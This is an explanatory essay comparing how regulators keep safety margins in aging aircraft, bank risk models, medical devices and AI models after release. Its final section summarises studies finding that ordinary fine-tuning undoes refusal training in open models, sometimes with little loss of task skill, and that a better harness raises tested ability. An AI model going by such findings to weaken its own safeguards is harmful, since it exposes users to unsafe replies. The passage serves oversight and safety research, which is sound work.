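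The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, its account of the accident and investigation, gives the aircraft's age as 89,680 flights and 35,496 hours, or about 24 minutes per flight. On early 737s, Boeing overlapped the edges of neighbouring skin panels and relied on glue to carry the load between them. The glue often bonded badly, moisture got in, and corrosion pushed the panels further apart. The rivets then had to carry the load, and the shape of their holes concentrated the stress. Small cracks grew from many neighbouring holes and suddenly joined up.

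Engineers had expected metal straps inside the fuselage to stop any long crack, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. Several tests and the fleet's history seemed to confirm this. Since a flap would be obvious, the extra inspection programme for older 737s left out the thin fuselage skin.

The FAA let Aloha's aircraft make about 50 per cent more flights between major inspections than Boeing's recommendation implied. Aloha inspected each aircraft every 15,000 flying hours and Boeing recommended every 20,000, but Aloha's aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. At this aircraft's average flight length, 15,000 hours meant about 38,000 flights, compared with about 25,000 in 20,000 hours at the flight length Boeing had assumed.

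In 1987 the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the pair of joints known as S-4, on the left and right of the fuselage. Boeing had published instructions for inspecting several other pairs as well, and cracks had already appeared in two of those joints on other aircraft. An FAA employee later testified that the agency chose S-4 because its statistics showed that joint was more likely to crack, and because it had considered how much work the inspections would involve. The joint that failed on Flight 243 was S-10, on the left, which the order did not require airlines to inspect.

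Aloha did not follow the order perfectly either. After the accident, investigators found cracks in the right-hand S-4 joint, which the airline had inspected and repaired under the order. They concluded that the electrical test the FAA required would have detected these cracks when the airline inspected the joint. The records were too poor to establish whether technicians had done the test badly or not at all. A passenger had also seen a crack in the fuselage as she boarded, but did not tell the crew.

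The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. It listed as contributing factors the narrow scope of the FAA's order and the lack of a permanent repair for joints that Boeing and the FAA knew were troublesome.

The accident led to a long series of rules. Congress passed the Aging Airplane Safety Act in 1991, which required airlines to show that they had maintained an aircraft's age-sensitive parts adequately and on time. The FAA made corrosion control programmes mandatory and extended the extra inspections to the fuselage skin. The NTSB had asked for full-scale fatigue tests that simulated at least twice an aircraft's expected economic life. In 1998 the FAA began to require full-scale test evidence that new designs would not develop *widespread fatigue damage* within their design life. A structure has widespread fatigue damage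 when its cracks are so numerous, large and close together that it no longer meets the legal minimum for strength.

### The limit of validity

Until 2010, no rule stopped an airline from flying an aircraft beyond the point to which its manufacturer had tested or analysed it. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program*, a final rule published that November, introduced the *limit of validity*. This is the total number of flight cycles, flying hours or both up to which the manufacturer has demonstrated that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. Section 26.21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires manufacturers to set this limit for existing turbine-powered airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 75,000 pounds.

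The limit is the point beyond which nobody has shown that the maintenance programme is enough to keep the aircraft safe. An aircraft is hardly more dangerous one flight after the limit than one flight before it, but an airline may not fly it past the limit unless the FAA has approved an extension. Nuclear operators, by contrast, have kept their reactors running while postponing tests of the vessel steel.

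To set the limit, the manufacturer first identifies the parts that are prone to widespread damage, such as long rows of rivets under equal stress. Unless existing data already show that a part will last, it estimates when half the fleet would have such damage there if nobody intervened. Suppose the estimate for one joint is 90,000 flights. Under one method in the FAA guidance, special inspections would start at a third of that figure, or 30,000 flights, and the airline would rebuild or replace the joint at half of it, or 45,000. If inspectors could not reliably find the cracks, the airline would have to rebuild the joint at 30,000. (These factors of two and three determine when the work starts, unlike the factor in the earlier example, which determined how often to repeat an inspection.)

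The manufacturer can set an early limit that needs little extra maintenance or a later one that depends on many inspections and replacements, and it may take cost into account. A high limit therefore does not prove that an aircraft is strong. When manufacturers set the first limits for existing models, the only repairs and alterations they had to assess for widespread damage were those that the FAA had ordered. Other rules cover fatigue in repaired and altered structure, but two aircraft with the same limit may still be in different condition.

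Airlines can start flying a new design before its fatigue test is complete, but no aircraft may exceed half the number of flights that the manufacturer has simulated on the test airframe. For example, if the manufacturer has simulated 40,000 flights, each aircraft may make up to 20,000. This limit can rise as the test continues.

Anyone, not just the manufacturer, may apply to extend a limit. OMB.report's *Extended limit of validity*, a copy of section 26.23, classes an extension as a major design change. The applicant must provide the same kind of evidence as for the original limit, which will probably require another full-scale fatigue test. The FAA's guidance suggests allowing about four years for the tests and paperwork. Airlines that use the new limit must carry out any inspections or replacements it depends on. The principle that test evidence is valid only up to a stated amount of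 use may also be useful for AI models.

### How a crack on one aircraft becomes a duty for the fleet

Airlines must send the FAA *service difficulty reports* under section 121.703 of Title 14. The listed events include fires, smoke in the cabin and engines that flame out in flight (LegalFix's copy of the section, *Service difficulty reports*). Airlines must also report any other fault that, in their opinion, has endangered an aircraft or may do so (FAA notice on GovInfo). The deadline is 96 hours (Aeronautical Repair Station Association, *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*). In 2012 the FAA clarified how this deadline applies to aircraft that are out of service for more than 72 hours of scheduled maintenance.

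For a fatigue crack, the FAA asks for a sketch, the crack's length, direction and position, and the number of flights or hours the aircraft had flown. It also asks whether airlines have found similar cracks on other aircraft. If an airline suspects widespread damage, it should also tell the manufacturer and, if possible, hand over the damaged metal for examination. When inspectors find cracks, the manufacturer should check whether its deadline for rebuilding the joint is still early enough. It can postpone the deadline if further tests or dismantled old aircraft show that the structure lasts longer than expected.

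Manufacturers usually respond to a fault with a *service bulletin*, which tells airlines how to inspect or repair the part. The FAA can make the work compulsory by issuing an *airworthiness directive*, such as the 1987 order on the S-4 joints. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when a product is unsafe and others of the same design are likely to have or develop the same fault. The FAA can therefore act before a second aircraft cracks. An operator breaks the law every time it flies an aircraft that does not comply, even if it has since modified the part. The operator may propose another way of dealing with the danger, but the FAA must approve it first.

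Limits of validity rely on these directives to make airlines do the work that supports the limit. If a manufacturer is relying on an inspection but has not yet written the instructions for it, it must give the FAA a binding schedule for writing them. The schedule must leave enough time for the FAA to issue a directive and for airlines to act on it before the most heavily used aircraft reach the point at which inspections should start.

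Reporting works only if people recognise a fault and pass it on. The NTSB found that Aloha's pilots and mechanics had come to accept signs of corrosion as normal. Boeing had reviewed Aloha's maintenance and noted that the airline's most-flown 737s had deteriorated. It preferred to discuss the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's inspector was denied access to them. The NTSB called for clearer criteria on what manufacturers and airlines must report. Regulators can also draw too narrow a conclusion from good reports, as the FAA did when it ordered inspections only of the joints most at risk according to its statistics.

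### Flying far from an airport on two engines

Permission to fly a twin-engine aircraft on remote routes depends on how often its engines stop. According to FAA (2003), a proposal to revise the rules, airlines had to keep such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport until 1985, when the FAA began to allow some to fly further away. Flights beyond this limit are called *extended operations*, or ETOPS, and an approval specifies how many minutes from a suitable airport the aircraft may be.

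If one engine stops, the other must keep running until the aircraft lands. If engines stop at random 0.05 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that the second engine will also stop during a two-hour diversion is 0.05 × 2 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. At a rate of 0.03, the chance is about one in 11,000 for a three-hour diversion, so a lower failure rate can make up for a longer diversion.

To get a new combination of aircraft and engine approved based on its service record, the manufacturer normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience across the world fleet. For approval up to 120 minutes, the FAA also allows at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the last 12 months. The manufacturer must then issue instructions to keep the world fleet's shutdown rate low. In the copy of section 21.4 published by ARSA (2024), the limit for 120 minutes falls from 0.05 to 0.02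 once all airlines have made the corrections that the approval requires, and the limit for 180 minutes is 0.02 from the start. Manufacturers also report the shutdowns, the world fleet's shutdown rate and each airline's use of the aircraft to the FAA (section 21.4, CustomsMobile copy).

An airline must show that it can achieve and maintain the required reliability before it receives permission, and must monitor its engines afterwards, under CustomsMobile's *Appendix P to Part 121*. Its action levels are in section 121.374, in the version on eCFR in August 2026:

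| Permitted distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours that trigger a review |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | More than 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | More than 0.03 |
| Beyond that | More than 0.02 |

These are also 12-month averages, and they cover all engines of the same type on the airline's ETOPS aircraft. An airline that exceeds its level must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors. Within 30 days, it must send the FAA a report of its investigation and any corrective action needed. Whatever its average rate, an airline must also report every unplanned shutdown within 96 hours. It must then investigate the cause and propose a correction that the FAA accepts. Under this section, an airline does not automatically lose its permission when its rate is too high.

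That restraint makes sense, because shutdowns are so rare that a single airline's rate is weak evidence of how reliable its engines are. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 80,000 engine-hours. If it flies 180-minute routes, a third shutdown within 12 months triggers a review. Even if its engines met the world standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it would have three or more shutdowns in about 22 per cent of years by chance. If their true rate had risen to 0.05, it would still have two or fewer, and so avoid a review, in about 24 per cent of years. For an airline with only two such aircraft, a single shutdown exceeds all three levels.

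The calculation for the second engine also assumes that the two engines fail independently, which would not be true if the same mechanic had made the same mistake on both. Section 121.374 therefore restricts work on both engines during the same maintenance visit if a mistake in that work could make them fail. If the airline can't avoid working on both, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person supervise, and someone must check the work afterward.

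Airlines also have to look for deterioration before an engine stops. They must track how much oil each engine uses and compare every top-up with the running average. They must also make sure that each engine stays far enough below its temperature and rotor-speed limits to power the aircraft alone through a long diversion.

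## How do regulators respond when a model or device starts to fail more often?

A bank's risk model or a blood test has no part that visibly wears out, so the only sign of trouble is often that it fails more than it should. Inspectors can't look for cracks, as they do in a fuselage, or break samples, as they do with a reactor's steel. The failures may also be so rare, like engine shutdowns at a small airline, that a bad year is due to chance. Banking regulators have this difficulty too, and they have published how often their own test of these models will give the wrong result.

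### The Basel test of bank risk models

Regulators require a bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies to hold *capital*, which is funding from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold for their trading. Capital is expensive, so these banks have a reason to prefer models that make their trading look safe.

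The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets the international standard for checking these models, and national authorities put that standard into their own rules. The current text, *Internal models approach*, took effect in January 2023. Every day the model must produce a *value-at-risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. Comparing past forecasts with actual results is called *backtesting*. If the value-at-risk is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, that day is an *exception*. An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average over 250 trading days, or about a year.

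The bank counts exceptions separately for two daily results, and only the higher count matters. The actual result includes trades made during the day, which can cause losses the model was not meant to forecast. The hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost if it had kept the positions it held the evening before. Both results leave out fees and commissions, because steady fee income could hide trading losses.

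A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate the forecast or the result, so missing data can't lower its count. The bank must document and explain every exception. It may disregard one only if the loss came from a risk with too little market data to model, the bank already holds separate capital for that risk that exceeds the day's loss, and the supervisor does not object.

The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone and determines a multiplier. The probabilities in the last column come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

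| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of this result if the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | Under 0.1% |

The multiplier applies to the capital figure from the bank's model. If that figure is €100 million, five exceptions raise the requirement from €150 million to €170 million, and ten raise it to €200 million, leaving aside the other parts of the calculation. In the red zone, the supervisor must either raise the multiplier or stop the bank from using the model. It can also withdraw a model in the amber zone if it has severe basic faults.

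The multiplier therefore acts as an allowance for uncertainty. A bank with a doubtful model can keep trading, but it must hold more capital in case the model is wrong. The Committee chose the increases to roughly offset the error implied by the exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the forecast covers 98 per cent of days instead of 99. If trading results follow a bell curve, the forecast would have to be about 13 or 14 per cent larger to cover 99 per cent, and raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 increases it by 13 per cent. When choosing the figures, the Committee also took into account that real markets produce extreme losses more often than a bell curve predicts.

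The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) had already set the same zone boundaries, but called the middle zone yellow. Its basic multiplier was 3, and five exceptions called for an increase of about 0.40, which is also 13 per cent. The two sets of multipliers are not directly comparable, because the capital figure was based on value-at-risk in 1996 and is now based on *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days. The backtest still uses value-at-risk, so it no longer directly checks the number that determines a bank's capital.

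The 1996 text only urged banks to prepare for both kinds of count, while the current text requires both. National rules have also differed. Section 217.205 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014 edition) required US banks to count exceptions once a quarter over the previous 250 business days, using actual losses.

### False alarms and missed faults

A bank enters the amber zone when its model has five exceptions in a year, and an accurate model has a 10.8 per cent chance of five or more. The Basel Committee explains the start of the zone by noting that an accurate model has five exceptions or fewer 95.88 per cent of the time. The remaining 4.12 per cent is less than half the false alarm rate, because it leaves out accurate models with exactly five exceptions.

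The same guidance gives the chances of missing an inaccurate model, from which one can work out how often the test catches it:

| Share of days the forecast really covers | Chance of amber or red | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 97.3% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

If losses follow a bell curve, a loss forecast that covers 97 per cent of outcomes instead of 99 per cent is about a fifth too low.

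Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would reject only 1.4 per cent of accurate models, but would accept 37.5 per cent of models with only 97 per cent coverage. The Committee therefore decided against a single cut-off. It advises supervisors to ask a bank in the amber zone for more information about its model before acting.

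The meaning of an amber result also depends on how common inaccurate models are. Suppose that 90 out of 100 banks have accurate models and the other ten have models that cover 97 per cent of days. In an average year, about ten of the accurate models and nine of the inaccurate ones will have five or more exceptions. A supervisor who assumed that every bank outside the green zone had an inaccurate model would be wrong about more than half of them. A red result would almost always indicate an inaccurate model, but only about two of the ten inaccurate models would produce one.

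Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. An accurate model tested once a year for ten years has a 68 per cent chance of leaving the green zone at least once. A supervisor should expect this and not treat a single amber year as a serious failure, but a bank with a bad model can also claim that its amber year was due to chance.

The test is also slow to detect a change. Suppose a model's coverage drops overnight from 99 to 97 per cent. After three months, most of the 250 days still date from before the drop, and the chance of five or more exceptions is only about one in three. The chance rises to about 56 per cent after six months, and reaches 87 per cent only after a full year, when all the older days have dropped out of the count.

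These probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent. In a market crisis they tend to cluster, so a bank could have five in a fortnight. The count also ignores the size of each loss, so a loss €1 above the forecast counts the same as a loss ten times the forecast. The Basel Committee acknowledged in 1996 that the test had limited power to tell good models from bad ones, but kept it because it thought an imperfect rule with clear penalties was better than leaving everything to supervisors' judgement.

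### Testing a model on ordinary days

A value-at-risk backtest yields little information from the 247 or so days a year when nothing unusual happens. The Basel Committee now requires a second test that uses those days too. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily profit or loss produced by its risk model with the hypothetical profit or loss from the systems it uses to value its positions. If the risk model leaves out something that affects the desk's profits, such as a particular interest rate, the two figures will differ even in a calm market.

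The bank compares the figures over 250 days, using two statistics. The first is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of figures put the days in the same order from worst to best. The second is the largest gap between the two distributions. The gap at any given amount is the difference between the share of days on which one figure is at or below that amount and the share on which the other is. A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the largest gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone if the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest gap is above 0.12.

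A desk in the red zone must stop using the model to calculate capital and use a standard formula instead. The same happens if the desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year against a 99 per cent forecast, or more than 30 against a 97.5 per cent forecast. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions a year at 99 per cent and about six at 97.5 per cent. Before a desk that failed the comparison can use its model again, it must return to the green zone and have stayed within the exception limits over the past 12 months. If less than 10 per cent of the bank's capital requirement for market risk comes from desks that pass both tests, the whole bank loses permission to use its own models.

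This test resembles the monthly reactivity check on a reactor, except that both of its figures come from the bank's own calculations. If the systems that value the positions are wrong in the same way as the risk model, the two figures will agree and the test will not detect the error.

### Incident trends in medical devices

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires the manufacturer of a medical device to specify in advance how often it expects the device to cause problems, and to tell regulators if problems become more frequent. The rules are stricter for serious incidents, which manufacturers must report within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable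 must report it anyway.

Article 88 of the regulation deals with less dramatic problems: incidents that are not serious, and side effects that the manufacturer expected. A single rash under an adhesive patch tells a regulator very little, but a large increase in rashes might mean that something has changed in the glue. The manufacturer must file a *trend report* if three conditions are met:

- the frequency or severity of the incidents has risen by a statistically significant amount
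- the rise could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks
- it has led, or may lead, to risks that the benefits do not justify

The baseline is the frequency or severity of incidents that the manufacturer expected over a stated period and recorded in the device's technical documentation and product information. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and must include them in its surveillance plan. Article 88 sets no threshold for statistical significance.

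Significance thresholds of 5 per cent and 1 per cent would both be compatible with Article 88, but the choice greatly affects how likely a manufacturer is to notice a rise in failures. Suppose a manufacturer expects 1 per cent of patients to get a rash from its patch, and 1,000 patients use the patch each quarter. It should see about ten rashes a quarter. Under the 5 per cent threshold, it must investigate when chance alone would produce at least that many rashes less than 5 per cent of the time, which happens at 16 rashes. Under the 1 per cent threshold, it can wait until there are 19. If the true rate rises to 1.5 per cent, the manufacturer has about a 43 per cent chance of noticing in the next quarter under the 5 per cent threshold, and about an 18 per cent chance under the 1 per cent threshold.

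With many more patients, even a trivial change can be statistically significant. If 100,000 people used the patch and the number with rashes rose from 1,000 to 1,100, chance would be very unlikely to explain the rise, but each patient's risk would have increased by only 0.1 percentage points. This is why the law also requires a significant effect on the balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer has a lot of discretion in judging that effect, and an interest in concluding that the balance is still acceptable.

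*Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting*, a September 2025 draft from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together national regulators, explains these duties. The draft, which would not be legally binding, tells manufacturers to set thresholds in the technical documentation and compare incidents with them. Manufacturers should choose the statistical technique that best suits their data, and may use qualitative judgement where there are too few figures. They should count incidents worldwide, because European incidents alone may be too few to show a trend.

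The draft's examples include skin irritation from a device worn on the body, and a minor fault that a manufacturer has to reclassify from "remote" to "occasional". Another is a laboratory analyser whose chemicals foam, so that it adds too little of them to a cholesterol test. One wrong cholesterol reading seldom does serious harm by itself, but frequent wrong readings could put many patients on the wrong treatment. A diagnostic test can also need a report because it misses more infections than stated in its documentation, which is the nearest equivalent to a bank model with too many exceptions.

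A new kind of incident has no baseline, so under the draft the manufacturer analyses it, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds it to the documentation with an expected frequency. After that the incident counts as expected, and only an increase in its frequency would be a trend. This is reasonable for a harmless nuisance. But a manufacturer could make a worsening device look stable by raising the expected frequency each time more incidents came in, much as a nuclear operator can restore a calculated margin by refining its analysis. A regulator needs to see the earlier baselines to notice this.

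### Who receives the reports, and when

Under the regulation, trend reports go through a European database to the regulators of the countries where the incidents happened, and to the *notified body*, the independent organisation that checked and certified the device before it went on sale. A regulator can assess the trend for itself and order the manufacturer to act. It must then inform the European Commission, the other national regulators and the notified body. The Commission must monitor the database for patterns, which could reveal a problem that no single manufacturer can see. According to MDCG, manufacturers should send trend reports to national systems until the database is fully working.

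Article 88 sets no deadline in days, although the regulation allows the Commission to set one. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers would complete a preliminary analysis before they file, covering possible causes and whether the risk is unacceptable. Regulators would then not have to sort through dozens of trends that arose by chance. However, the analysis would delay reports, and a manufacturer unsure about a trend has more freedom to wait than one unsure about a serious incident. After filing, the manufacturer should send updates if it finds another cause or other affected devices. It can close the case when, for example, incidents have dropped below the threshold and no new countries have reported any.

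Article 86 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* also requires manufacturers to write *periodic safety update reports* for every device except those in the lowest risk class, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The report must give conclusions about benefits and risks, the main findings from clinical follow-up after sale, and any corrective action. It must also include the volume of sales, an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. These figures are needed to interpret the number of incidents. If complaints about a patch double from 10 to 20 while the number of patients doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the complaint rate is still 1 per 100 patients.

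| Device class | Minimum frequency of updates | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| IIa (low to medium risk) | Every two years | Notified body; regulators on request |
| IIb (medium to high risk) | Every year | Notified body; regulators on request |
| III (high risk) | Every year | Notified body, which must review it; regulators can see both the report and the review |

Implants follow the reporting route in the last row whatever their class.

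These intervals may soon become longer. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Its evaluation had found that the existing rules made devices safer but often at disproportionate cost, and the Commission worried that small firms would stop supplying some products. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their reports after the first year and then every two years, or sooner after a significant change. Manufacturers of class IIa devices would update theirs only when necessary. The deadline for reporting serious incidents would go from 15 to 30 days, unless the incident involved death, a serious decline in health or a threat to public health.

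The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed the proposal as still in the legislative process in March 2026. A two-year interval between regular reports would do little harm if trend reporting caught problems sooner, but trend reports depend on thresholds that manufacturers set themselves. The regular report is one of the few occasions when someone outside the company must review a high-risk device's figures even if no problem has been flagged.

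### Medical devices that contain AI

The manufacturer of an AI model that reads scans may want to retrain it several times a year, and a full regulatory review each time would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts *predetermined change control plans*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The EU's December 2025 proposal would similarly let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on a plan that allows specific changes without prior notification (RAPS, *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*).

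The hard part is deciding how far a change may lower performance. Suppose a model finds 95 per cent of tumours, and its plan allows any update that lowers this figure by no more than one percentage point. Five updates that each just pass could bring the model down to 90 per cent, even though the manufacturer followed the plan every time. A fixed minimum, such as 94 per cent on the same test, would prevent this. For reactors, a fixed limit of this kind is called an acceptance limit.

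*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) argues that FDA guidance recognises the need for continued oversight but does not specify how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. Its source is a 2021 article, which supports the claim better for early guidance than for anything the FDA has issued since. The FDA treated the question as unsettled in 2025, when it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use.

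A change control plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. A model can get worse without any such change if hospitals start to admit different people, laboratories switch to new equipment, or a new disease produces the same symptoms as a known one. The model's calculations stay the same, but the relationship between its inputs and the patients' health has changed since it went into service.

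The most common measure of accuracy, the *AUC* (area under the curve), can stay almost the same when a model starts to fail more often. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who will fall ill than to one who will not, so it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Suppose a model correctly gives one group of patients a 5 per cent risk and another a 10 per cent risk. If the true risks double to 10 and 20 per cent but the model's estimates stay the same, it will still rank the second group above the first, and its AUC will hardly change. But a doctor who treats only patients with an estimated risk above 15 per cent will leave the second group untreated, although one in five of them will fall ill. The model has lost its *calibration*, meaning that its percentages no longer match how often patients fall ill.

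Chakraborty reports that this happened to several hospital models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers had built them before the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the mix of patients and the way hospitals ran tests. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but underestimated the danger to those with unusual signs of inflammation. He doesn't say how many patients were affected or how large the error was, so his account is better evidence of how such a failure can occur than of how serious this one was.

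His own numbers come from a simulation in which a model runs for 12 months while the disease it predicts gradually becomes more or less common. The model's AUC stays at about 0.83 throughout, but after the fourth month its average calibration error climbs from 0.02 to 0.12. The average harm from the worst 5 per cent of predictions rises from 0.08 to 0.28. This measure is borrowed from finance and calculated in the same way as the expected shortfall in the Basel rules. Both calibration error and average harm exceed their safety thresholds by the sixth month, when a hospital could require extra human review or suspend the model.

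The simulation shows that the AUC alone is an inadequate alarm. It doesn't show that a real hospital would get its warning in the sixth month, since Chakraborty chose how fast the patients changed and where to put the thresholds. A hospital would also have to wait to learn which patients fell ill, and it might have few cases to judge by. The model also affects the outcomes used to evaluate it. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, fewer of them will fall ill and the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. Recalibrating it on that basis would make it less safe.

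Monitoring can also be unfair to small groups of patients, because large errors in their cases may barely affect the average for the whole hospital. Checking each group separately would reveal such errors, but each check would use fewer cases and add another chance of a false alarm.

### Early warnings in automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles cannot wait for enough serious crashes to reveal a change. Some use *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the vehicle's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough for its intended use. Suppose the argument relies on the vehicle failing to notice a pedestrian at a crossing no more than once in 100,000 encounters. Most such failures hurt nobody, because the pedestrian waits or the car was going to stop anyway, but the manufacturer can still count them. If the claim is true, a million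 encounters should produce ten or fewer failures on average, so 25 would be strong evidence against it even if nobody was hurt.

Like the Basel comparison on ordinary days, the indicator gives a warning before the rare event that people worry about. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not record the miss, so the manufacturer needs a second source of data, such as a different sensor or people who review the recordings.

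## What changes the safety margin of an AI model after release?

After release, an AI model's safety margin depends on changes such as retraining, new tools and longer conversations. Running the model doesn't change its weights, whereas running a reactor makes its vessel more brittle.

Changes after release can affect a model's *ability* (what it can do with the software and tools around it), its safeguards, its *exposure* (how many people use it and for what), or only the developer's knowledge of it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that new information and new ways of enhancing a released model could change its assessed risk, and called for developers to repeat their risk assessments when this happened. Researchers have since measured several of these effects.

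### Further training

Developers and customers often *fine-tune* a released model, which means training it on a small set of extra examples to suit it to a particular job. A bank might fine-tune a model on its past letters to customers. Fine-tuning can undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, even if every new example is harmless.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how fine-tuning affects safety in two small models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, on 100 ordinary questions and instructions with good answers, then gave it a standard set of harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. The share of unsafe replies rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the increase.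 The share rose from zero to 85.7 per cent in a version of Llama first trained on 256 more refusals, and from zero to 59.6 per cent in one first trained on about 10,000.

The team also tried LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The results for the standard version of Llama were very different:

| Fine-tuning | Unsafe replies | Score on a general knowledge test |
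|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Each question in the knowledge test has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Training all the weights on 5,000 examples therefore almost ruined the model, and a customer would probably notice. The last row is more worrying in practice because the model lost only three points on the knowledge test but now gave unsafe replies to nearly half of the harmful requests. A customer who checked whether it could still do its job would find little wrong. With Qwen, the same treatment produced only 9.1 per cent unsafe replies.

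The fine-tuned models apparently still recognised harmful requests. Guo and colleagues traced the signals for refusing and complying through the network's layers and found that the signal for refusing was still there, but the signal for complying was now stronger. When they copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the start of a reply, they recovered 97 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten examples of refusals brought unsafe replies back to zero. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that process sound, which refused less but could still detect harm. This kind of damage is therefore much easier to repair than brittle steel, provided that somebody tests for it.

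Choosing the fine-tuning examples carefully helps only a little. Some researchers had attributed the loss of safety to a few unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training. But when Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples with the least conflict, more than half of the replies were still unsafe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful material did. A training method designed to protect the parts of the network involved in refusing preserved much more of the original behaviour.

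Guo and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and they say it is still unknown whether the largest models are as fragile. Who does the fine-tuning also matters, because a developer that runs it on its own servers can test the result before the customer uses it. If a customer downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model independently, the developer may never learn that a less safe copy exists.

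### New tools and surrounding software

A model needs other software to do more than produce a single reply. This software, often called a *harness*, determines what information the model receives, what it can keep between steps and which tools it can use. A better harness can greatly increase the model's ability without changing its weights.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's results on two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model must write notes on anything it will need later. The other harness carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was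 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the other.

Those two scores came from different settings for how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The gap remains when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

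Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the better harness than at its highest setting with the standard harness. The maximum setting also cost less with the better harness, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

A harness could make as much difference to a dangerous skill as it did to puzzle games. Suppose the test had measured hacking, and the developer had set its acceptance limit at 80 per cent. At the maximum setting, and with no uncertainty allowance, the remaining margin would be 17.3 points on the standard harness and minus 18.6 on the better one. The first figure was a bad estimate if the better harness already existed when the developer ran its tests, but if a customer wrote it a year later, the estimate may have been right at the time and the system's ability has since grown.

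Readers comparing scores can easily miss differences in the harness, the software around the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra was still far ahead, but a large part of the apparent improvement came from the harness.

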